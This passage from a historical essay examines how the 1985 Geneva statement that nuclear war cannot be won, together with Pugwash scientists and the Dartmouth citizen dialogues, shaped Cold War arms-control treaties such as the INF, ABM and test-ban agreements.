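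Two years after the statement, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under agreed counting rules. Both governments had proposed that total before the Geneva summit.

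Neither treaty followed directly from the sentence. The INF Treaty became possible because Gorbachev stopped making it depend on SDI in February 1987, and because he accepted foreign inspectors, whom Khrushchev had refused. The National Security Archive dates his acceptance of inspectors to around the time of the summit. In a letter of 5 December 1985, he offered to let American observers visit places where they suspected a nuclear test, although Reagan did not join his testing halt. Gorbachev gave up more with this offer than with the sentence, because it exposed Soviet secrets.

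But the sentence probably made such concessions easier to defend at home. If nobody can win a nuclear war, a government that gives up twice as many missiles as its rival loses little that it could have used. Gorbachev needed this argument more than Reagan did, which may be why he emphasized the sentence so much to Soviet audiences. Vladimir Shcherbitsky, the party leader in Ukraine, called it fundamentally important in a speech in which he also accused Washington of seeking superiority. Reagan could answer conservative critics of the INF Treaty with words he had used since 1982, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5. Shultz recalls that both leaders cited the sentence "again and again" in later meetings. They reaffirmed it as their "solemn conviction" at the Moscow summit of 1988, in a statement reproduced by Alpha History, and the negotiators put it into the preamble of START.

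It is hard to say how much the sentence mattered. Soviet economic trouble, Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and the trust between him and Gorbachev all made the treaties more likely. The treaties might well have come without the sentence, though I suspect they would have been harder to explain.

### What summit records can show about sincerity

The Geneva records are American summaries, not transcripts. White House staff circulated edited versions in October 1986, days before the Reykjavik summit, so that Reagan could refresh his memory of Gorbachev's style and techniques. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War*, two notes of one session survive, one more polished than the other. Memoirs add scenes that are missing from the notes. Shultz remembers that Reagan's defence of SDI was followed by a long silence, and that Gorbachev then said "I can see that you really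 mean what you say". The official record of that meeting does not include that line and has Gorbachev dismissing the argument as partly "one man's dream".

Both men were also speaking to an adversary they wanted to reassure, so their professions of peace are weak evidence of their motives. What they refused to trade is better evidence. Reagan passed up a 50 percent cut in the most dangerous Soviet weapons because he would not give up SDI. This could mean that he cared more about an American advantage than about reducing the danger, but his offers to share the system and his disgust at mutual destruction fit better with a sincere wish to reduce it. The National Security Archive concludes that Gorbachev came to see SDI as a personal conviction of Reagan's, rooted in his abhorrence of nuclear war.

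Private Soviet papers are more useful. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who had helped prepare the Soviet positions, wrote in his diary on 24 November that the military balance had not changed, but that the leaders now understood that nobody would start a nuclear war. Four days later Gorbachev sounded more guarded at a large meeting of party officials, where he said that Reagan was "maneuvering" and called the defence industry's work sacred. Like Khrushchev in 1955, he was speaking to an audience that expected orthodoxy, so the speech does not show that he privately doubted the statement.

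### Reaffirmations and threats

President Joe Biden and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Geneva on 16 June 2021. China had already endorsed it, so Britain and France were the only two of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not. Meier (2021), in *Why non-nuclear weapon states attach importance to a P5 affirmation*, reports that British and French officials seldom defended their refusal in public. In private, Meier says, they argued that the sentence would make their deterrents less credible, or that it was meaningless because nobody could trust China and Russia.

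The first objection has some logic, because a small force like de Gaulle's can deter only if the enemy believes that its owner would use it. Meier thought this reasoning was exactly what worried countries without nuclear weapons, since a limited nuclear war would probably spread to them. He accepted that the sentence was trivial if taken literally, but he hoped agreement on it would weaken the case for new war-fighting weapons and help keep China and India from abandoning their promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

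Britain and France gave way a month later. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of all five countries affirmed the sentence and added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. This addition protected the British and French position. The Russian text again used the verb for unleashing a war.

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Putin warned countries that might interfere of consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he put his nuclear forces on special alert. In September 2022 he said he was not bluffing about using every means to defend Russian territory. That November the Russian foreign ministry reaffirmed the January declaration. In 2024 Putin expanded the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons to include an attack by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear power.

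These threats do not strictly contradict the sentence, because a government can believe that nuclear war would be a disaster and still exploit other people's fear of it, as Schelling had advised Kennedy to do over Berlin. But they show that signing the sentence does little to restrain a leader who wants to use that fear. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but this is weak evidence that the sentence influenced Putin, who had other reasons to hold back, including American warnings and China's public opposition.

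The treaties that followed Geneva have ended. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the 2010 successor to the START treaty, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, though his foreign ministry said Russia would keep to the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but when New START expired on 5 February 2026 he declined to prolong it and said he wanted a new, modernised treaty.

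## Pugwash and other contacts between scientists

Soviet and American scientists met privately during the Cold War to talk about nuclear war, most famously at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with their long-serving secretary-general, the Polish-born British physicist Joseph Rotblat. Admirers credit the conferences with part of the test ban and much of the ABM Treaty. If they are right, these agreements required both a shared interest in survival and someone to convince leaders that a particular weapon endangered both sides.

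### The manifesto and the first meeting

The Pugwash conferences grew out of the alarm that followed the Bravo test. On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement at a London press conference (The Caravan, *Editor's Pick*, 2025) that he and ten others had signed. The signatories, most of them Nobel laureates, included Albert Einstein, who had died that April. They warned that nuclear weapons "threaten the continued existence of mankind" and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger.

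The signatories included a Pole but no Soviet scientist. Russell had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who sent a cautiously favourable reply, approved by the party leadership, asking for a meeting to edit the text. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020), a study based on Soviet archives, suggests that one reason nobody in Moscow signed was that the meeting never took place.

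In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including China and Japan, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The organisers invited them as individuals, not as representatives of governments. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) lists their three aims as influencing governments, keeping scientists in touch with each other, and educating the public. They talked in private and published a statement afterwards, as did later conferences. By 1962 attendance had grown to 175.

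### Eaton's money

The village was the birthplace of Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist with a fortune in steel, coal and railways. Four days after Russell's press conference, Eaton offered to pay for the scientists' meeting if they held it at his lodge there. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), Russell's circle rejected this condition and a similar offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the meeting in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis of 1956 made travel uncertain, and they went back to Eaton.

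| Conference | Main source of money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | Eaton | Participants set up a permanent committee |
| Lac Beauport, Canada, spring 1958 | Eaton | Moscow told its delegates to press for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests |
| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | An Austrian foundation; Eaton gave $10,000 towards American travel | Moscow told its delegates to condemn American and British action in the Middle East |
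| Baden, Austria, summer 1959 | The same foundation | Moscow told its delegates to reject Western objections about inspection |
| Pugwash, August 1959 | Eaton | Discussion of chemical and biological weapons |
| Moscow, November 1960 | Soviet Academy of Sciences | Private Soviet–American talks followed |

Eaton's office did much of the work, typing up nearly 1,000 pages during the Lac Beauport meeting and later sending a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The Baden organisers did without his money and staff, and Rotblat thought the conference was less effective as a result.

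But Eaton also liked publicity. He befriended Khrushchev, criticised American foreign policy in interviews, and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. That September an American news agency quoted him as saying that "his" next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three American members of the Pugwash committee responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which one of them, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, edited. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor shaped their content, and that he could attend in future only as a guest. Historians have usually dismissed Eaton as naive, but Zaidi argues in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* that he was genuinely committed to peace.

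The Americans had reason to worry about their reputations. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd, a Democrat, portrayed the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended as dupes. Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, finds that this did the scientists little harm under Kennedy, but that Johnson avoided them. In September 1964 Johnson's national security adviser refused to send the customary presidential greeting, after a State Department official privately warned of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". The American group still needed money, and in 1967 it asked Eaton for another $10,000.

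### Delegates with instructions

The Soviet party leadership approved every delegate. In 1957 it sent three scientists from the Academy, led by the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, a vice-president of the Academy and a party member since 1932. The fourth delegate, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and also watched the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Delegates to Lac Beauport received twelve pages of instructions, which included mentioning the Soviet satellites as proof that mankind had to choose between coexistence and war.

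The Soviet delegates were still serious scientists, and some understood the danger better than their leaders did. A. P. Vinogradov, a delegate at Lac Beauport, had helped draft the 1954 article on hydrogen bombs that the Soviet leadership suppressed.

After the Moscow conference of 1960, the participants publicly described the discussions as cordial and constructive. In their private report, however, Topchiev and the other Soviet delegates told their superiors that they had quarrelled with the Americans from the beginning, and called the biochemist Paul Doty a provoker. Lüscher explains that the delegates had to convince the party that they had defended its line, and their Western colleagues that they had influence in Moscow. Their report of quarrels is therefore weak evidence that they learned nothing.

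Pugwash participants did take ideas home. At Lac Beauport the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, suggested private talks between small groups of Soviet and American scientists. In June 1958 Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev, with the support of Kurchatov and Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons. The party leadership approved it that month, but the first talks did not take place until after the Moscow conference.

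A year later Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper in favour of deterrence. Topchiev passed it to the Central Committee with the comment that Szilard wanted "a cynical price list of cities liable for mutual annihilation". Topchiev advised against printing it, because Soviet editors would have to attack it and that would spoil relations with Szilard, a useful contact. Schelling's comparison of secure forces to an exchange of hostages thus reached the Soviet leadership in some form by 1959.

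Western governments also tried to use the conferences. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at that year's Dubrovnik meeting. An embassy telegram reported that Washington was "very relaxed" about it, but hoped the scientists would discuss subjects such as development rather than disarmament.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The best-documented claim for Pugwash's influence concerns defences against ballistic missiles, which both superpowers were developing in the 1960s. Some American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both countries less safe. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's, and a defence can stop 100. The defence does little against a full attack, since 900 missiles get through. But a government that strikes first faces only 100 missiles in reply,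 and its defence can stop them all. In a crisis, both governments therefore have a reason to attack first.

The defence would also speed up the arms race, because the rival would need more missiles to be able to retaliate. If one in ten of its missiles would survive a first strike and the defence would stop half of those, the rival would need 2,000 missiles instead of 1,000 for 100 to get through.

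The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists learned this reasoning from Americans and persuaded their leaders of it. His argument has four steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the argument to the Russians at the Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. The Americans had developed it without the Russians, so Pugwash spread the idea but did not produce it.

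At least one important Soviet scientist, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, changed his mind. He became head of the Soviet group that year and was deeply sceptical in January, but he was more sympathetic later in 1964, after several smaller meetings with Americans. Evangelista's evidence includes the recollections of two American scientists who met him before and after this change. They were on the side trying to persuade him and might have exaggerated their success, but his initial resistance is easy to believe. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a discussion of newer work on Pugwash, Evangelista adds that Soviet participants did not at first accept mutual deterrence, and that Americans worked hard to persuade them.

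The scientists had access to Soviet leaders, but it is harder to show that they persuaded them. Several knew members of the government's arms control commission, and Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. In 1967 the leadership noticed that a senior scientist and a military official had disagreed about missile defence at that year's conference. Soviet officials attended a meeting of a Soviet–American study group that December. But Evangelista found very little direct evidence of a scientist putting the case to Brezhnev or Kosygin.

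The final link is that the leaders agreed to limits because they accepted the argument. In the treaty of May 1972, each country promised to build no more than two small systems, one around its capital and one around a missile field. By then Soviet officials were using the American reasoning in public and in private talks. They may have believed it, or just used language they knew the Americans would welcome.

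Another good explanation is that the American government was making the same case. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara told Kosygin that missile defences would lead each side to build more offensive missiles. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and offence was immoral. So three years after Millionshchikov's change of mind, the scientists had either not reached the Soviet premier or not convinced him. Soviet leaders could have learned the argument from American officials over the next few years.

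Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the ABM Treaty. Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. The Soviet system around Moscow worked poorly, and some advisers doubted that any system could stop a large attack. If the leaders shared that doubt, they gave up little by signing. They may also have wanted to stop the United States from pulling ahead, since it was building its own system and had better electronics. Evangelista thinks enough Soviet optimism about missile defence remained for the scientists' warnings to matter, but the available documents do not settle this.

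Other judgements vary. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, thought he had made a strong case, but Abrams had helped to found an international physicians' movement against nuclear war that the book also credits with influence. Kubbig (1998) concluded from previously neglected sources that Pugwash mattered as a place to communicate but had clear limits. Kraft and colleagues say that it arguably changed the climate in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly.

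Kubbig's and Kraft's cautious judgements fit the evidence best. Scientists probably gave Soviet experts an understanding of missile defence that made the treaty easier to negotiate and to defend in Moscow. It is uncertain whether the Soviet Union would have signed without their help. If neither side had a defence that worked, an agreement was likely to be acceptable anyway, because it would hardly change the balance.

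### The test ban

The scientists discussed a test ban more than any other subject, taking it up at nine of the first eleven conferences. On the American side, their influence came mainly through Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He attended the 1958 conference at Lac Beauport and then told Eisenhower's science advisers that a ban would not endanger American security. After the 1960 conference he told the State Department that the Russians were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. Weeks later he became Kennedy's science adviser, and Carl Kaysen remembered him as a driving force behind the negotiations. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his Soviet contacts had been very important to him in that effort.

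Wiesner clearly influenced Kennedy, though Kennedy would have wanted a ban without Pugwash. Wiesner's information from Moscow was also less reliable than it seemed. The Soviet Union resumed testing nine months after the Moscow conference, and during the Senate hearings of 1963 conservative senators accused Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner. The scientists may not have known what their government planned. Even a friendly scientist who honestly reports his own opinion can mislead people about what his government will do.

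Soviet and American scientists also tried to solve the problem of inspections. At the London conference of September 1962, some of them suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, which no foreigner would have to staff. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections. This was one of the few times an idea from a Pugwash meeting appeared in a leader's letter within months. But the stations were meant for the comprehensive ban, negotiations for which failed, and the partial ban of 1963 did not need them.

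The physicist Andrei Sakharov gave a more direct account of influence in his *Memoirs* (1990). In the summer of 1962, he wrote, his colleague Viktor Adamsky reminded him of an old American proposal to ban tests that were easy to detect and leave out underground ones. Sakharov took the idea to Slavsky, who listened sympathetically and promised to pass it on. Some months later Slavsky told him there was interest at the top. Sakharov was proud of his part in the treaty.

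The conversation very likely took place, but the rest is less certain. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests as a first step in April 1959, and Moscow rejected a Western draft of the partial ban in August 1962, around the time Sakharov visited Slavsky. Khrushchev therefore already knew the option existed. Sakharov may have shown him that a leading Soviet weapons designer considered a partial ban safe, which would have been useful when his generals objected. Sakharov did this as a trusted insider, and Pugwash played no part.

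### The academies

The talks that followed the Moscow conference became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Doty organised the American side after Szilard fell ill. Two dozen specialists who met repeatedly could argue at greater length than 175 people in a conference hall, and much of the persuasion over missile defence took place in these smaller meetings. The American government did not always welcome them. Evangelista and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to its disarmament agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

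The group stopped meeting in the 1970s, and by 1980 relations between the countries were bad again. In January of that year the Soviet government banished Sakharov, by then a dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. The American National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars with the Soviet Academy in protest, but the same year it created a Committee on International Security and Arms Control to talk to foreign scientists about nuclear weapons. Its members included Wolfgang Panofsky and Richard Garwin, physicists who had long advised the American government and could tell Soviet colleagues which ideas it had already rejected and why.

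Sakharov's case exposed a weakness in all these contacts, because Soviet scientists could take part only if the state allowed it. He wrote to the Pugwash Conferences in 1975 and 1982. He intended the second letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never reached the meeting and arrived in the West only months later. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026), a conference paper, interprets the letters as a critique of both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of Pugwash itself.

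### Star Wars and seismometers

After Reagan proposed SDI in March 1983, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet space research institute, was his deputy and later succeeded him. Both men had talked regularly with the American academy's physicists. Sagdeev and two of his former American partners describe the committee's work in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

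In its studies, the committee advised the Soviet government not to copy SDI, since it could defeat an American space defence more cheaply with countermeasures. This applied the lesson of the 1960s to a new technology. Velikhov already knew the weaknesses of space-based defences from taking part in secret reviews of Soviet proposals, including one to put interceptors in orbit. In December 1984 he travelled to Britain with Gorbachev, who was not yet leader, and he became one of Gorbachev's close advisers. In Geneva, Gorbachev told Reagan that an attacker could always overwhelm a shield by adding missiles, an argument that Velikhov's committee had studied in detail.

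Soviet restraint was incomplete. In May 1987, Soviet engineers launched a test model of an orbiting laser weapon, which failed to reach orbit. The scientists' advice may have had more effect on diplomacy than on weapons development. If countermeasures were cheap, Moscow had less reason to refuse other agreements because of SDI. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from Gorky, made this case at a forum in Moscow in February 1987. Two weeks later, Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on missiles in Europe conditional on limits to SDI. Given the timing, Sakharov's argument may have influenced him, but Gorbachev also faced economic difficulties and wanted a treaty.

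The seismic project grew out of the moratorium on nuclear tests that Gorbachev announced in July 1985 and started on 6 August. Reagan would not join, and opponents of a ban still argued that the Soviet Union could hide tests in huge caverns. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Velikhov suggested that scientists build their own laboratory to detect explosions, and said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it". Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, offered to look for partners in the West. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint stations around the main test sites of both countries. Velikhov did need permission for this, which he got over a weekend, and he signed the agreement.

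American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, with the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise. They chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers usually study. Von Hippel and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a recording made in Norway in September 1979. Waves from a distant earthquake fill the recording at ordinary frequencies, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stands out at higher ones. The teams also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried such waves. Two years later, Soviet seismologists came to Nevada to do the same.

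Khrushchev had refused to let in two more teams of inspectors, but now a private American group was installing instruments near the main Soviet test site. The scientists were only partly responsible for this reversal, since Gorbachev had offered Reagan in December 1985, five months before the agreement, to allow observers at suspicious sites. They gave his offer a practical form and Americans something they could inspect.

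The project's stations also helped American supporters of a test ban. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained, but the Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

Velikhov and his partners then tried the same method on other disputes. In 1987 he took American congressmen to a Siberian radar that the Soviet foreign minister later admitted was a breach of the ABM Treaty. American negotiators had refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, saying that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. On 5 July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser with a nuclear missile aboard, and Soviet physicists detected neutrons from the warhead from a helicopter 70 metres away. The test demonstrated one way of checking a ship but left open how governments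 would use it.

The clearest case of an idea becoming policy came at the end of the Soviet Union. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an American physicist who studied uranium markets, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that his country dilute the uranium from unwanted warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 the United States bought fuel made from 500 tons of this uranium, the contents of about 20,000 warheads. Neff's part is well documented. But the bargain was far easier to reach than anything Topchiev could have proposed, because Russia was desperate for money and no longer an ideological rival.

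### How the contacts helped

In the better-supported cases, scientists on both sides began with a technical question that each could check. A Soviet physicist could see without trusting an American that a few interceptors could stop a retaliation already weakened by a first strike, or that seismic signals from explosions and earthquakes differ at high frequencies. This gave the two sides a common model of the danger. Molotov, who reasoned about nuclear war from Marxist doctrine, had lacked such a model. Scientists who shared it could still disagree about policy. Szilard and Topchiev agreed about what hydrogen bombs would do to cities but disagreed about whether to threaten cities with them.

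Soviet leaders also had good reason to distrust an American official who told them that missile defences were bad for Soviet security, but less reason to distrust Millionshchikov or Velikhov, whom they had approved and could watch. The loyalty that made Soviet delegates difficult to talk to at some conferences therefore made them more credible to their own leaders afterwards. American scientists likewise had influence when a president wanted their advice, and lost much of it under Johnson, who did not.

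Finally, the scientists kept ideas available until leaders wanted them. In 1958 experts discussed a network of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and Americans began to install one in 1986, after Gorbachev had come to power and Velikhov had become his adviser. The scientists had little control over the timing. They could offer something workable to leaders who were already looking for a way to reduce the danger, but when leaders were not looking, as in Washington after 1981, they could do little except prepare and wait.

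### Who wrote the record

Much of the evidence comes from the people whose influence is in question. Rotblat wrote the standard early histories of Pugwash, and Wiesner, Sakharov and von Hippel all described their own successes. They knew what happened at the meetings but were seldom present when a government made its decision. Participants are also more likely to remember the ideas that governments adopted than the many they ignored. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists two more practical obstacles for historians, the private nature of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure.

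The Soviet archives do not remove this bias. Evangelista worked in the files of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, where a particularly valuable document was a report by Millionshchikov on fifteen years of Pugwash. Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, to persuade the government to keep supporting his group, so he had good reason to claim a share of the credit. The Politburo and military papers that could confirm or refute his account are only partly open.

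## Dartmouth meetings, go-betweens and churches

The editors, writers, former officials and clergy who met their Soviet counterparts from 1960 had no common subject like that of the Pugwash scientists, who could check each other's calculations. They could, however, help leaders sound out the other side without making commitments. Historians have made large claims for one of them, Norman Cousins, the American editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, who had helped to found SANE, a group that campaigned against nuclear testing.

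### The Dartmouth Conferences

In 1959 Cousins went to Moscow and proposed that prominent citizens of the two countries meet to talk in private. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), he said that Eisenhower had asked him to go. In his account, Eisenhower thought that diplomats took fixed positions early because they feared that any concession would look weak, while private citizens could explore without penalty and report back if they saw an opening. Philip Stewart, a participant in the later meetings, writes in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*, however, that the idea was Cousins's own and Eisenhower gave it his blessing.

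Cousins proposed the idea to the Soviet Peace Committee, which reported to the party's Central Committee and had never organised a meeting with Americans who were not pro-Soviet. The committee agreed in October 1959. Alice Bobrysheva, the Soviet interpreter, was convinced that Khrushchev had personally intervened.

The first meeting took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, from 28 October to 4 November 1960. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) lists the ten Soviet participants, who included a playwright, a composer, a film director, an economist and the general secretary of the Soviet Baptist union. The Americans included George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow, the choreographer Agnes de Mille, Jerome Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow. Wiesner and Rostow were both working in Kennedy's White House within months. The Ford Foundation paid for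 the meeting, and the organisers consulted the State Department. *The New York Times* welcomed the meeting but expected some readers to wonder if the Russians had "hoodwinked" another group of Americans.

The participants agreed to speak only for themselves and to keep the talks off the record. Stewart points out that the word "private" meant little in the Soviet Union, where law and practice put the state's interests above everyone else's. The party officials who supervised the Soviet side wanted a platform for their policies. Yuri Zhukov of *Pravda* delivered the official line for years, and by the early 1980s the two sides had agreed to confine such speeches, which they called "dumping", to the first hour.

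The group did not meet between July 1964 and January 1969. In 1970 the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, took over the American side and later published Stewart's book. The meetings also moved closer to government. American participants received official briefings, and in 1981 Reagan's first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, suggested points for them to make.

In the 1980s much of the discussion took place in small task forces. Paul Doty, the biochemist from the Pugwash talks, and Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for American studies, led one on arms control that met 15 times between 1983 and 1992. In 1986 Arbatov supplied copies of the proposals the Soviet delegation had just made at Reykjavik. Another task force, on regional conflicts, met about twice a year from 1982. Its leaders were Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's prime minister, and Harold Saunders,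 an American diplomat who had written up the White House's use of the hotline in 1967.

After the Soviet Union broke up, members of the regional task force used the same method in former Soviet republics. In 1993, a year before official peace talks began in Tajikistan, they brought together people from the two sides of its civil war. Saunders, Diamond and colleagues argue in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that nothing else could have prepared the way for negotiation early in the war. The task force had less success with Armenia and Azerbaijan. Citizens of both countries met twelve times between 2001 and 2007 to discuss the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and they drafted a framework for a settlement. Neither government adopted it, and Azerbaijan retook the region by force in 2020 and 2023.

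### What the meetings changed

The founders of the conferences hoped to affect the ideas that surrounded policy, and Stewart writes that nobody expected the conferences to influence policy directly. Saunders and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for this kind of influence, which is that participants in Dartmouth and a few similar dialogues wrote many of the speeches and articles that became Gorbachev's new thinking.

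That may well be true, but it does not show that the meetings gave those people their ideas. The party sent to Dartmouth the specialists it trusted to deal with Americans, and Gorbachev later turned to much the same specialists for advice. Arbatov and Primakov would have been important without the conferences. Nobody has compared participants with similar experts who never went, which would be needed to separate the effect of the meetings from that of selection.

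Saunders, who helped run the conferences, admits that the impact of such efforts is sometimes hard to assess precisely. The publisher's summary of *Dialogue Sustained*, Voorhees's history of the conferences and the fullest one available, says nobody can ever measure their influence precisely, but calls it substantial. The United States Institute of Peace has paid for hundreds of dialogue projects around the world. A report it commissioned in 2015 found that relatively few comparative evaluations had looked for effects beyond the participants (USIP).

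### Andover and the Pope's broadcast

The third Dartmouth conference opened in Andover, Massachusetts, on 21 October 1962, the day before Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. The Americans offered to put their Soviet guests on the next plane home, but the Russians said they would stay if the Americans would.

Cousins said the meeting became "something of a minor clearing house" between the governments. He said Pope John XXIII had asked the participants to find out whether both sides would welcome a papal appeal for Moscow to withdraw its ships and Washington to lift its blockade. Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy thanked the Pope but replied that the issue was the missiles already in Cuba. Felix Morlion, a Belgian priest who headed a university in Rome, told an audience at Vassar College ten years later that he had been the intermediary between the Pope and Kennedy (Vassar's *October 19, 1972*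 (1972)).

John XXIII broadcast his appeal on 25 October, begging all governments to hear humanity's cry for peace and blaming neither side. *Pravda* printed his words on its front page the next day. According to Crisis Magazine's *A War Prevented*, a Catholic account, the appeal let Khrushchev withdraw as a man of peace rather than a coward, which he did two days after *Pravda* printed it.

The Pope's appeal may have made retreat less humiliating, but the order of events is weak evidence that it caused the retreat. In the same days, Kennedy made concessions over Cuba and Turkey, Khrushchev had reason to fear an American attack, and U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, also appealed to both leaders. *Unsung Mediator* quotes Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, telling senators that U Thant's intervention had led to the diversion of the Soviet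 ships. The timing counts against both appeals, because the ships carrying missiles had begun to turn back by 24 October, before the Pope spoke and probably before U Thant's message reached Moscow. Khrushchev therefore gave up little when he agreed to withdraw his ships.

Cousins's account of that week also shows how memory can make a story more dramatic. He remembered watching Kennedy's speech on a Sunday, and said that Kennedy had threatened to destroy the missiles if they were not gone by six o'clock on Saturday. He said the participants reached his house in Connecticut at about 5:30 that evening, just as the radio reported that Khrushchev had agreed. But Kennedy spoke on a Monday, and Khrushchev announced his decision on the following Sunday. Kennedy's reply, in the State Department's *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), went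 out that afternoon. On the Saturday evening, Robert Kennedy was still telling the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer the next day. The participants surely did hear the news together and celebrate, but the Saturday deadline is doubtful.

### Cousins as a go-between

Cousins said the Vatican chose him for a mission to Moscow because of the access he had gained through Dartmouth and his part in the messages of the crisis week. He carried a request for the release of Josyf Slipyj, the Ukrainian Catholic archbishop, whom the Soviet authorities had held since 1945. He also asked that Soviet believers be able to obtain Bibles. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Cousins met Kennedy in November 1962, and Kennedy urged him to convince Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and thought a test ban an important step towards them.

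Khrushchev received Cousins in mid-December. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, later recorded Cousins's account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. On the Vatican's instructions, Cousins complained that Soviet propaganda had distorted the Pope's statements during the crisis. He warned Khrushchev not to read the Pope's statements as a move away from the West. Khrushchev answered that some of his journalists "don't know how to handle good news".

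Khrushchev at first refused to free Slipyj. In Cousins's account, printed in the Ukrainian magazine *Patriyarkhat*, Khrushchev accused the archbishop of collaborating with the Germans and said that releasing him would be the worst way to improve relations with the Vatican. Cousins told him that it would be the decent thing to do. Moscow released Slipyj within weeks, and he reached Rome in February 1963. This is the clearest result of the mission, because Cousins made a specific request and Khrushchev granted it after first refusing. It was also a small concession that earned Khrushchev some goodwill. In March the Pope received Khrushchev's son-in-law, a newspaper editor, in Rome.

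### Private remarks and official offers

Cousins encountered a misunderstanding about the test ban that unofficial contacts had helped to create. Zhukov told him that Soviet leaders thought an offer of three inspections and three automatic seismic stations fully met American requirements. He cited a conversation in which, he claimed, Wiesner had said that two or three inspections would be enough.

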